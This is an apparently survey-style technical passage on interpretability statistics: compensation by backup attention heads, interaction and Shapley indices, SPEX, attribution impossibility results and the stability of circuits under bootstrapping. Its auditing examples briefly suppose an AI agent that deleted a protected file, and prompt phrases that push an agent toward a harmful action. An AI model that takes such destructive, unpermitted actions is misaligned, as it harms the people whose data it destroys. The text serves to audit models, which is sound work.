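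$B$ is a net sum, so it is not an upper bound on backups or anything else. It can include counterweights that Gupta and colleagues had not identified, and opposing changes can cancel within it. They tested the difference more directly in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it in place for the rest of the network. The suppressing heads weakened their opposition, as they had after a full ablation. The backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, so they seem to respond to wider changes in the computation rather than to the missing signal itself.

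The balance also varied greatly with model size, even when the removed heads had similar direct contributions.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Release of suppression | Net response of other heads | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

The table omits MLP layers and normalization. Released opposition explains most of the repair in the smallest model and none of it in the billion-parameter model, so neither account holds for every network. The margin rose slightly after the ablation in both models. In the largest model, it fell by about two thirds of the removed contribution, so on this task ablation understates the heads' direct contributions less there than in the two smaller models.

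Even there, some heads had a protective effect although the net response was small. The net response of the other heads had been only 0.07, but when Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads in the largest model at their original outputs, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

### Small contributions that add up

Ablating a single component can also leave an answer unchanged even when no other component compensates. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked what colour a strawberry usually is, and kept the cases where the model said red but could also report the blue in the picture when asked. They then set groups of attention heads to zero at the last token.

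In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together switched 68.4% of the answers to the colour in the picture. For 85.5% of these answers, removing any single head was not enough to cause the switch. PaliGemma 3B was much less redundant. Removing eight heads switched 95.9% of its answers, and only 35.3% of those required removing more than one head. Removing one particular head switched 58.7% of all the answers.

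Lietzow and colleagues describe this as compensation and redundancy, but heads whose effects simply add up could produce the same result, without any head responding to the loss of another. If 21 heads each add 0.2 to a margin of 3, removing any one leaves the answer unchanged, while removing all of them takes away 4.2 and reverses it. In the experiments, single ablations reduced the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, even when they did not change the answer. An auditor who records only whether the answer changed would miss these contributions and could not tell a group of small causes from a group of backups. Comparing the joint loss of margin with the sum of the single losses, as Gong and colleagues did, would help separate the two.

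### What a near-zero ablation effect shows

If ablating one component has almost no effect on the metric, the rest of the network can produce nearly the same value without it, on the tested prompts and with the chosen replacement. This is useful to an engineer who wants to remove only that component. It does not mean that several such components can be removed together, or that the component played no part in the original output.

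An auditor can narrow down the explanation by checking the component's direct contribution. If it is large, something else is offsetting the loss. The auditor can then repeat the ablation with later components held at their original outputs to see how much of the effect returns. If the direct contribution is also close to zero, the component may be irrelevant or a dormant backup. The auditor can distinguish the two only by removing the component together with others.

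Whether the auditor needs to distinguish them depends on the purpose. Suppose the agent that deleted a protected file has a backup component that was completely dormant during that run. The backup did not affect the deletion, so an explanation of that event can leave it out. An engineer who disables the components that caused the deletion still needs to find the backup, because it could produce the same action next time.

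## Interactions and effects that do not add up

Two causes interact when their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Imagine a crop with an old variety that grows to 10 cm on any plot and a new variety that grows to 10 cm on dry plots and 20 cm on wet ones. Let $V$ be 1 for the new variety and 0 for the old, and let $W$ be 1 for a wet plot and 0 for a dry one. The height in centimetres is

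$$10+10\,VW .$$

If a dry plot has the old variety, changing only the variety or only the water adds nothing, but changing both adds 10 cm.

A regression with a product term usually includes each predictor separately too:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2+\beta_3X_1X_2+\varepsilon .$$

Raising $X_1$ by one unit now changes the expected outcome by $\beta_1+\beta_3X_2$. The coefficient $\beta_1$, often called the main effect of $X_1$, is therefore its effect only where $X_2$ is zero. Recentring $X_2$ by subtracting $m$ changes the coefficient of $X_1$ to $\beta_1+\beta_3m$ but leaves every prediction the same. This is why centring changed the sign of Gelman's income coefficient. In the crop example, the main effect of the new variety is 0 cm if dry plots are the zero point, 10 cm if wet plots are, and 5 cm if zero is halfway between them.

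### Lewontin's objection to variance shares

Shares of variance depend on the population but not on the zero point. If variety and water are independent, we can divide the variance in height into a part due to the average difference between varieties, a part due to the average difference between wet and dry plots, and a remainder due to the interaction between variety and water.

| Field | Variety | Water | Interaction |
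|---|---|---|---|
| Half the plants new, 90% of plots wet | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% of plants new, half the plots wet | 9% | 82% | 9% |

Plant variety accounts for most of the variance in one field and little in the other, although the plants grow by the same rule in both.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article about estimates of heritability (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). He argued that an analysis of variance describes one population in one range of environments and does not separate the causes of a trait. We can divide a wall between two bricklayers by counting the bricks each man laid, but we can't do this if one man mixed the mortar and the other laid the bricks.

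Variance shares are useful for prediction within the population they come from, although this doesn't answer Lewontin's point about causes. A breeder working with one field can use that field's shares without assuming that they apply elsewhere. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) reports that the division of genetic variance into additive, dominance and interaction parts has been very influential in animal and plant breeding.

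Defenders of variance shares also reply that interactions are usually small. But an interaction's small share of the variance is weak evidence that the effects of causes simply add up. In both fields above, the new variety grows taller only with water, yet the interaction accounts for 9% of the variance. Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. In an experiment with four equal groups, the interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many observations.

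Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. Finding that varieties or locations differ does not identify the gene or soil property responsible. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thinks several of Lewontin's observations are correct and still under-appreciated.

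Scores in an audit already depend on the choice of prompts. If two triggers interact, including more prompts with one can raise the other's share of the variance.

### Two gates with the same Shapley values

Explaining a single output avoids the dependence on a population, but interactions still complicate attribution. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are on, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is on. With both inputs on, both gates output 1, and the question is how much each input contributed.

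| Measure for each input | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing it | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of adding it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value averages the first two rows, so it is the same for both gates. If the output is a harmful action, an engineer can stop it in the AND case by disabling either input, but must disable both in the OR case. The engineer cannot tell from the Shapley values which case applies.

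Removal effects distinguish the gates, but they can make an input to the OR gate look irrelevant, as happens with backup heads. The Shapley value avoids this by giving that input 0.5 and an unconnected input zero.

What distinguishes the gates is how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. With $v(S)$ as the output when only the inputs in $S$ are on, this is

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing),$$

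which is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. It has the same size as the shared portion in commonality analysis but the opposite sign. The shared portion of 0.72 for GPT-2 small's primary and backup heads is therefore an interaction of −0.72 logits.

### From functional ANOVA to interaction indices

Functional ANOVA extends the division used for the crop to any function of independent inputs. It writes the function as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on, with every term averaging to zero over each of its inputs. Suppose each gate input is on half the time, and let $s$ be 1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. The gates become

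$$\text{AND}=\tfrac14(1+s_1+s_2+s_1s_2),\qquad \text{OR}=\tfrac14(3+s_1+s_2-s_1s_2).$$

The interaction terms for AND and OR have opposite signs, but a term's variance depends on the square of its coefficient, so the sign is lost. Each of the three varying terms accounts for one third of the variance in both gates, and an auditor who reports only variance shares cannot tell AND from OR. The scores that Du and colleagues use for independent variables would give each input of either gate two thirds of the variance, because they count an interaction toward every variable in it.

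The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999, keeps the sign. For inputs $i$ and $j$ out of $n$, it is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\not\ni i,j}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the interaction of the pair when the inputs in $S$ are also on, and the index averages it over all such sets. Opposite interactions can cancel in this average. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. Any two inputs behave like an AND gate when the third is off, with an interaction of 1, and like an OR gate when it is on, with an interaction of −1. These average to zero, so the index is zero for every pair.

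The values of this index also don't add up to the output. Three later proposals restore that property by limiting the size of the groups of inputs that can receive a value. The Shapley–Taylor index (2020) gives each group below the maximum size its interaction when all other inputs are off, and averages over contexts only for groups of the maximum size. Faith-Shap (2023) chooses the values that best predict $v(S)$ over all subsets, using weights related to the Shapley value. *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) lets inputs arrive in groups and averages what each group adds on arrival.

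The table shows these indices computed with groups of at most two inputs. In each cell, the first number is the value of each input and the second is the value of each pair.

| Index | AND | OR | Two of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, −1 | 1/3, 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1/3, 0 |
| Joint Shapley | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9, 2/9 |

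Joint Shapley values are the same for AND and OR, so they don't help the engineer. They are meant to measure what a group contributes, including what its members contribute separately. Harris and colleagues give the example of a pair that never changes the output when both members are added together, although each would change it if added alone. An interaction index gives the pair a negative value, but its joint Shapley value is zero. In their analysis of film reviews, they can compare the contribution of "disappointed" with that of "won't" and "disappointed" together.

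The voting column shows that the indices can differ even in whether they give pairs any credit. Shapley–Taylor assigns all the credit to pairs, while Faith-Shap assigns it all to single inputs. Both sets of values add up to 1, so we can't choose between the indices by requiring that values add up.

### Searching long prompts with SPEX

A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), a method from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoids checking every combination by assuming that only a few matter. It represents the model's output as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group of inputs. These are the functional ANOVA terms that result when each input is kept half the time, as in the formulas for the gates. The method has three steps:

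1. Run the model on three batches of masked prompts. The patterns of masking combine the unknown Fourier coefficients into 256 sums per batch. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one of them.
2. Repeat each batch with a chosen set of inputs switched from masked to unmasked or the reverse. This changes the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the switched inputs. The pattern of signs over many repeats therefore identifies the group. Kang and colleagues choose the switches using an error-correcting code, which can identify the group even if smaller coefficients corrupt some signs.
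3. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other sums, which may leave more sums with a single large coefficient, and repeat the search.

The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but it is still large. In the main experiments, prompts with 467 to 973 inputs needed 39,168 runs each.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the R² between the explanation's predictions and the model's outputs on random masks. The table compares SPEX with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a linear equation without interactions. The last column shows Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all subsets equally, computed with the largest groups that were feasible. The inputs are words for film reviews and for DROP, a test of reasoning about paragraphs, and sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

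| Task and number of inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | Too costly |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | Too costly |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 | Too costly |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | Too costly |

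SPEX's advantage is that it works on long inputs. When the input is short enough for the auditor to list every pair, listing them works about as well as SPEX. The comparison is unfair to SHAP because its values are meant to add up to the output on the full prompt, rather than to predict outputs on random masks.

High faithfulness is also weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's behaviour near the original prompt. Random masks of a 1,000-word prompt almost always keep between 450 and 550 words, so the score measures how well the explanation predicts the model's response to text with about half its words missing. If a behaviour needs ten particular words, only one random mask in 1,024 keeps them all, so an explanation could miss that behaviour and lose almost no R².

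Editing the input directly is a useful check on an attribution. Kang and colleagues gave models a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time, and SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". Llama 3.2 3B was right 11.8% of the time. For that model, SPEX gave negative values to many words in the scenario's last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may cause strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence should have made the right answer easier to find.

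On HotpotQA, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than the other interaction indices tested. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much this agreement shows, because the annotators marked text without grouping it into combinations like those SPEX reports. It also points out that only a few datasets have been used as tests.

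### Cheaper searches and their limits

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using another regularity. In film reviews and image captions, when a large group of inputs had one of the strongest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member did too. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, typically about 200. It matched SPEX's faithfulness with roughly a tenth as many runs and was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear method.

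The trees do less well when large groups of inputs matter but their smaller subgroups do not, as with a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each input is on half the time, neither has any average effect, so a tree built by splitting on one input at a time has no basis for splitting on either first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations with larger groups.

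They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, set 5,000 random subsets of them to zero, one subset at a time, and measured accuracy on history questions. Using the results to decide which heads to remove produced more accurate pruned models than using a linear method or picking the best of 5,000 random subsets.

However, a linear search, which ignores interactions, can be enough for choosing heads to ablate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for arithmetic problems. Its linear method performed about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500. The comparison is too uneven to rank the methods, because the linear method searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only 96 and had a tenth of its original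 budget.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct successor, ProxySHAP. ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP fits trees too, but can estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. It also calculates the trees' interactions much faster, which makes deeper trees practical. Across 54 datasets of several kinds, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method.

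The correction can make estimates worse, because its noise grows with the number of inputs and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For larger problems, the number of runs should be far above $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the largest group size. With 100 inputs and groups of three, that means far more than 10,000 runs. On a model that matches images with captions, the correction added considerable computing time without improving the estimates.

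All these methods depend on the model having a suitable structure. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that, in the worst case, the computation needed to extract interactions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Probability and log-odds

An interaction can also come from the scale used to measure the output. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose two phrases each add 2 to the log-odds that an agent takes some action, whether or not the other phrase is present. The table shows the result for two prompts, one where the action is initially unlikely and one where it initially has an even chance.

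| Prompt and scale | Neither phrase | One phrase | Both phrases | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| First, probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Second, log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Second, probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The phrases do not interact in log-odds, but in probability they look somewhat like an AND gate in the first prompt and an OR gate in the second. This is because a fixed change in log-odds changes probability most near one half.

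Rescaling the output cannot remove every interaction. An input to an AND gate changes the output only if the other input is on, and no increasing transformation of the output can make that input's effect the same whether the other is on or off. Rescaling also cannot remove interactions in which one input reverses the direction of another's effect.

Log-odds are better for testing whether the network combines two phrases in a special way, because effects that add in logits would appear as an interaction in probability. Probability is better for estimating how much harm a second phrase would add, because expected harm depends on how often the action occurs. Accuracy is more extreme than probability, because an answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. Butler and colleagues found that interactions between heads within a layer increased in deeper layers, but they measured accuracy, so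 heads whose effects add in logits could have produced part of that pattern.

### The impossibility theorem

An attribution can be a poor guide to the effect of a change without any interactions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies even to a model with one input. For example, suppose the outputs of two models follow straight lines between the values shown.

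| Input | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of first model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of second model | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the actual input is 1 and the baseline is 0, any method whose attributions add up to the change in output must give 0.5 in both cases. But slightly raising the input increases the output of the first model and decreases that of the second.

The theorem generalizes this example under four conditions:

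- The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline (completeness).
- If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each attribution depends only on that input's function (linearity).
- The baseline includes values outside the range around the actual input that the user is asking about, and the input can vary continuously within that range.
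- The possible models include sufficiently flexible piecewise linear functions, as is typical for neural networks.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attributions alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates of correct answers for the two kinds, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

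$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1 ,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

It is therefore unsafe to make the common inferences that raising an input with a positive attribution will raise the output, or that the model ignores an input with a zero attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Complete interaction indices have the same problem, because the example above has only one input and so has no interactions to report.

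A worst-case theorem leaves open how often attributions fail in practice. They work for linear models, and knowing more about a model could rule out enough possibilities to make its attributions informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

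They propose defining the task and querying the model directly. To test whether raising an input raises the output, the user can raise it by several amounts and run the model each time. For two suspected causes that can each be on or off, four runs cover every combination and distinguish AND from OR. The theorem doesn't apply here because the user is no longer relying only on attributions. But direct queries test only what someone thinks to test, so attributions may still help in choosing the queries.

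### Does one component beat another in every subset?

Complete dominance, the strictest of Budescu's three criteria, replaces a single score with a series of comparisons. Applied to a network, it requires component A to produce a larger output than component B when added to every subset of the other components. It is closely related to the Shapley value, since

$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\sum_{S\not\ni A,B}w_S\,\big[v(S\cup\{A\})-v(S\cup\{B\})\big],$$

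where $\phi$ is the Shapley value and the positive weights $w_S$ add up to 1. The Shapley ranking depends on the average of these differences, while complete dominance requires all of them to be positive.

The following invented example with three components shows what the average can hide. The numbers are logits in favour of a harmful action.

| Other component present | With A | With B | Difference |
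|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The Shapley value of A is 0.5 higher than that of B. But in the intact network, where C is present, removing A leaves 4 logits and removing B leaves 3, so an engineer who can disable only one component should choose B. Neither component completely dominates the other, which correctly indicates that the choice depends on C.

Testing for complete dominance does not replace measuring interactions. The two inputs tie in both an AND gate and an OR gate, so an engineer can't use the test to decide whether to disable one input or both. The test can also be inconclusive because of a subset that would never occur in use, such as a network with nearly all its components removed. Luchman reports the proportion of subsets in which one predictor contributes more than another, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

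When there are only a few components, every combination can be tested. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) evaluated all 32 combinations of five components in the scaffolding around a language model agent and found 183 violations of submodularity, the rule that a component adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. An AND gate breaks this rule because the second input adds more once the first is on. Someone who builds a system by repeatedly adding the component with the largest immediate benefit could therefore miss a valuable pair.

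Testing every subset of 20 components would take about a million runs, and testing every subset of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is infeasible. An auditor can sample subsets instead. If A beats B in all of 300 random subsets, then with 95% confidence B matches or beats A in fewer than about 1% of the subsets that the sampling could produce. That is good evidence for a general ranking, but random sampling will almost certainly miss the intact network, which is only one subset. The auditor should always compare A and B with every other component present as well, which takes only two runs.

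## How stable an importance ranking is

If component A beats component B in 300 random subsets of components, an auditor can be fairly sure that A would beat B in most other subsets too. But every comparison used the same prompts, and B might beat A on new ones. Statisticians have the same problem when they rank predictors from one sample.

An analyst may want to know whether an effect is nonzero, how large it is, and whether it would still outrank another effect in new data. An invented example shows how these questions differ. The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error due to sampling.

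| Predictor | Estimated effect | Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

By the usual test, an effect is significant if its value in the last column exceeds about 2. C passes easily, although its effect is tiny. A passes and B fails, but the data are very weak evidence that A matters more than B, because their effects differ by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.20 if their errors are independent.

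### Significance and size

In a regression, the last column is the t-statistic. With $n$ observations and an error standard deviation of $\sigma$, it is roughly

$$t_j\approx\sqrt n\;\frac{\beta_j s_j\sqrt{1-R_j^2}}{\sigma}.$$

Within one regression, $n$ and $\sigma$ are the same for every predictor, so the t-statistic and Bring's corrected score give the same ranking. But quadrupling the number of observations would double every t-statistic without making any predictor more important. In a network, the auditor chooses the sample size, and with enough prompts almost any component connected to the output will have a statistically significant average effect.

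In 1989, Kruskal and Majors surveyed how scientists judged relative importance in papers on subjects including leaf rust in wheat and bond prices. Some researchers rank variables by significance, which *A framework for measuring the importance of variables* (Soofi, Retzer and Yasai-Ardekani, 2000) calls "an inappropriate indicator of relative importance".

### Bootstrapping shares and ranks

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by resampling the one sample the analyst has. For LMG shares, it has four steps:

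1. Draw $n$ rows at random from the $n$ rows of data, putting each row back after drawing it. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the regressions and recalculate every share, the rank of each predictor and the difference between each pair of shares.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the values of each quantity as its interval.

Grömping's software for the R language bootstraps relative importance metrics. By default, it uses 1,000 resamples and includes ranks and pairwise differences, according to R Documentation's *Functions to Bootstrap Relative Importance Metrics*. *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression* (Thomas, Zhu and colleagues, 2008) used bootstrap intervals for regressions with yes/no outcomes.

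The intervals are approximate. Grömping calls them "exploratory" in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* and found in simulations that they could miss the true LMG share about twice as often as intended, for example in 10% of samples instead of 5%.

Separate intervals for two shares are also a poor guide to their order, because they don't account for the correlation between the shares' errors. An interval for the difference does. Suppose two shares differ by 0.10 and each has a standard error of 0.04. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.04 and the order is fairly clear. If the correlation is −0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.07 and the order is doubtful.

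An interval for an LMG share can't show whether the share is zero. Adding a predictor never lowers R² on the data used for fitting, so even a column of random numbers usually gets a positive share. *Determining the Statistical Significance of Relative Weights* notes that bootstrap standard errors have the same limitation for relative weights and proposes a different bootstrap test. A simple check is to add a column of random numbers and see whether the real predictor's share is reliably larger. Even a share that passes this check doesn't imply a nonzero coefficient, because LMG does not satisfy exclusion.

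### How much LMG and PMVD vary

Grömping compared the variability of LMG and PMVD, the alternative that gives no credit to a predictor with a coefficient of zero. The simulations used four predictors, seven sets of coefficients, a range of correlations, samples of 100 or 1,000 observations, and an R² of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9. They generated 500 samples for each combination.

PMVD shares varied more than LMG shares when predictors were positively correlated, but usually slightly less when the correlations were moderately negative. PMVD was very stable for predictors whose true coefficient was zero. Its advantages were typically much smaller than its disadvantages, so Grömping preferred LMG on this criterion. In real applications, PMVD often puts the shares further apart, but it had not produced more statistically significant differences because its estimates also varied more.

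Some of LMG's stability comes from making the shares of correlated predictors more equal. In the earlier example with coefficients of 1 and 0, the shares were 0.51 and 0.49 at a correlation of 0.99. Both shares could then have narrow intervals while their order changed from one resample to the next. An analyst who wants to report a ranking should therefore bootstrap the ranks as well as the shares.

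In *Determining Predictor Importance In Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational And Distributional Conditions*, Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002) simulated regressions with four, six or eight predictors and counted how often each of eight measures ranked the right predictor first. That predictor had a correlation of 0.4 or 0.6 with the outcome, the others had a correlation of 0.3, and every pair of predictors was equally correlated. All eight measures therefore rank the same predictor first in the population, so any wrong ranking came from sampling error. LMG shares and relative weights did better than the commonly used measures, which included t-statistics and standardized coefficients. This is good evidence that averaging over orders makes a ranking more stable, though the simulation can't show which measure to trust when their population rankings differ.

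### Edge effects that vary between prompts

Researchers often explain a neural network's behaviour with a circuit, a set of components and connections that they select from the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and examines how much it would change with another sample.

The three tasks were naming who receives an object, choosing a verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and predicting a later year than the one in the prompt (Greater-Than). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

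Finding a circuit starts with scoring every connection, or edge, on each pair of prompts. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching effects for GPT-2 small on the name and year tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The average effect can still be reliable despite this spread. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. But the spread does show that the average can poorly describe the effect on any one prompt.

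Selecting edges can turn small errors in their scores into large differences in the resulting circuit. Suppose two edges have average scores of 0.51 and 0.50, each with an independent standard error of 0.03, and the circuit has room for only one. About 41% of samples will rank the wrong edge higher, and a circuit involves many such choices.

### Circuits under resampling

Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of 20 edges means sharing about 14. The average conceals large differences between models and tasks:

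| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Naming the recipient | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Many of the unstable circuits also fit the full models poorly. On the name task, the two Llama models' circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small. But poor fit doesn't fully explain the instability, because the Llama circuits for Greater-Than differed from the full models on only 21% of prompts and still had low overlaps.

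Average overlap was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. The comparison is hard to interpret, because the experiments may have differed in more than how prompts were sampled. A bootstrap is supposed to imitate the variation between new samples of the same size, but Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for the name task had an error of 66% under bootstrapping and 15% with new datasets.

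Changing the method could alter the circuit even more. In the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than, one set of choices gave a circuit of 28 edges, and another gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were also in the first (an overlap of 0.086). The second set used another prompt's activation instead of the mean as the replacement value, and combined scores over prompts with a median instead of a sum.

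Changing only the replacement value gave a circuit of 16 edges and an overlap of 0.571, which means all 16 were among the original 28. A low overlap can therefore reflect either a smaller version of the same circuit or a largely different one, so an auditor should also report the circuits' sizes.

Some edges stayed in the circuit under most changes of method. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small by varying the settings. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. An auditor could report how often each edge appears. This would distinguish edges that appear consistently from those near the cut-off.

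Méloux and colleagues recommend using at least 100 bootstrap resamples and suggest an average overlap above 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. In the table, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement meets this threshold. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and say that researchers need to discuss what a principled one would be. One difficulty is that overlap depends on circuit size. Replacing one edge in a circuit of six gives an overlap of 0.71, while replacing one in a hundred gives 0.98.

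They also acknowledge that they tested only attribution patching and its variants for finding circuits, on three simple language tasks. They expect other methods to have similar problems because those methods also average over a finite sample and select edges. Their overlap measure counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of edges.

### Intervals that allow for watching

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the auditor chose the number of prompts in advance. An auditor who checks the results after every batch and stops when an effect looks clear is more likely to report a false finding, because each check is another opportunity for one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that account for this repeated checking.

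The first step is to name the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. Asiaee writes it as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of prompts and a stated distribution of interventions. For activation patching, the score is the recovery

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $g$ is the metric in each run. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. This cut-off changes the question slightly, because a component with a recovery of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half scores 0.25 instead of 0.

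The second step is to replace the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true average, so the auditor may look at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version allows an error probability of $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ at sample size $n$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The interval extends on each side of the average by

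$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}} .$$

After 2,000 prompts, the interval extends by 0.070. It would extend by 0.030 if the sample size were fixed in advance, so allowing for checking the results as they come in more than doubles the width.

This version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, does not account for how much the scores vary. Asiaee's other version adapts to the variation by using imaginary bets. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval excludes every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the gambler soon reaches 20 units if $m$ is wrong, so the interval narrows quickly.

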